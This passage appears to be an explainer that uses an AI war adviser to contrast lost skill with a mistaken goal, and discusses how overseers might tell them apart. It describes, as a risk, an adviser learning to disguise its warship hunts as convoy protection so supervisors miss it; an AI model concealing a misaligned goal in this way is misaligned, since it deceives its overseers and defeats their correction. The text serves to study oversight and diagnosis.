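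The last remedy is the safest when the staff can't tell which failure they face, provided the adviser stops directing the war in the meantime.

Penalising the adviser each time the staff catch it hunting warships is riskier. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalties for misbehaviour can teach a system to misbehave in ways its supervisors don't notice. The adviser might learn to describe every hunt as protection for a convoy. Its orders would then look better, but its goal would be the same, and the staff would find the next failure harder to diagnose.

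### What the leader would see

The island campaign was a defeat under either explanation, but the two failures usually look different over a longer war. An adviser that has lost its skill tends to lose battles. If it wins only 30% of its battles at sea, it has about a 0.2% chance of winning the first five, so the leader will soon know that something is wrong.

An adviser with the wrong goal may still win 90% of its battles. It then has a 59% chance of winning the first five, the same as an equally skilled adviser with the right goal.

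The leader needs other signs of progress and should write them down before the war starts. If the aim is a settlement, they might include whether the enemy has answered an offer of talks by the third month and whether its government is becoming more willing to compromise. Both signs can get worse even while the adviser is winning. They can also mislead, since an enemy may refuse to talk for reasons unrelated to the adviser's plans.

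### What the 60 wins show about each failure

The adviser's 60 wins are evidence of its skill in familiar conditions, but they don't show whether its goal was a good peace or the destruction of enemy forces, because it would have won them with either goal.

The past wins are evidence against some other wrong goals. A goal that made the adviser lose one contest in ten would almost certainly have ended the winning streak.

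The staff could learn more about the adviser's goal from the plans it rejected. If a militia had offered to surrender on terms the leader would have accepted, and the adviser had recommended fighting on, that recommendation would be stronger evidence of a wrong goal than any of the listed results. The staff would still have to check whether the adviser had simply doubted the offer, which would be possible only if someone had kept the file.
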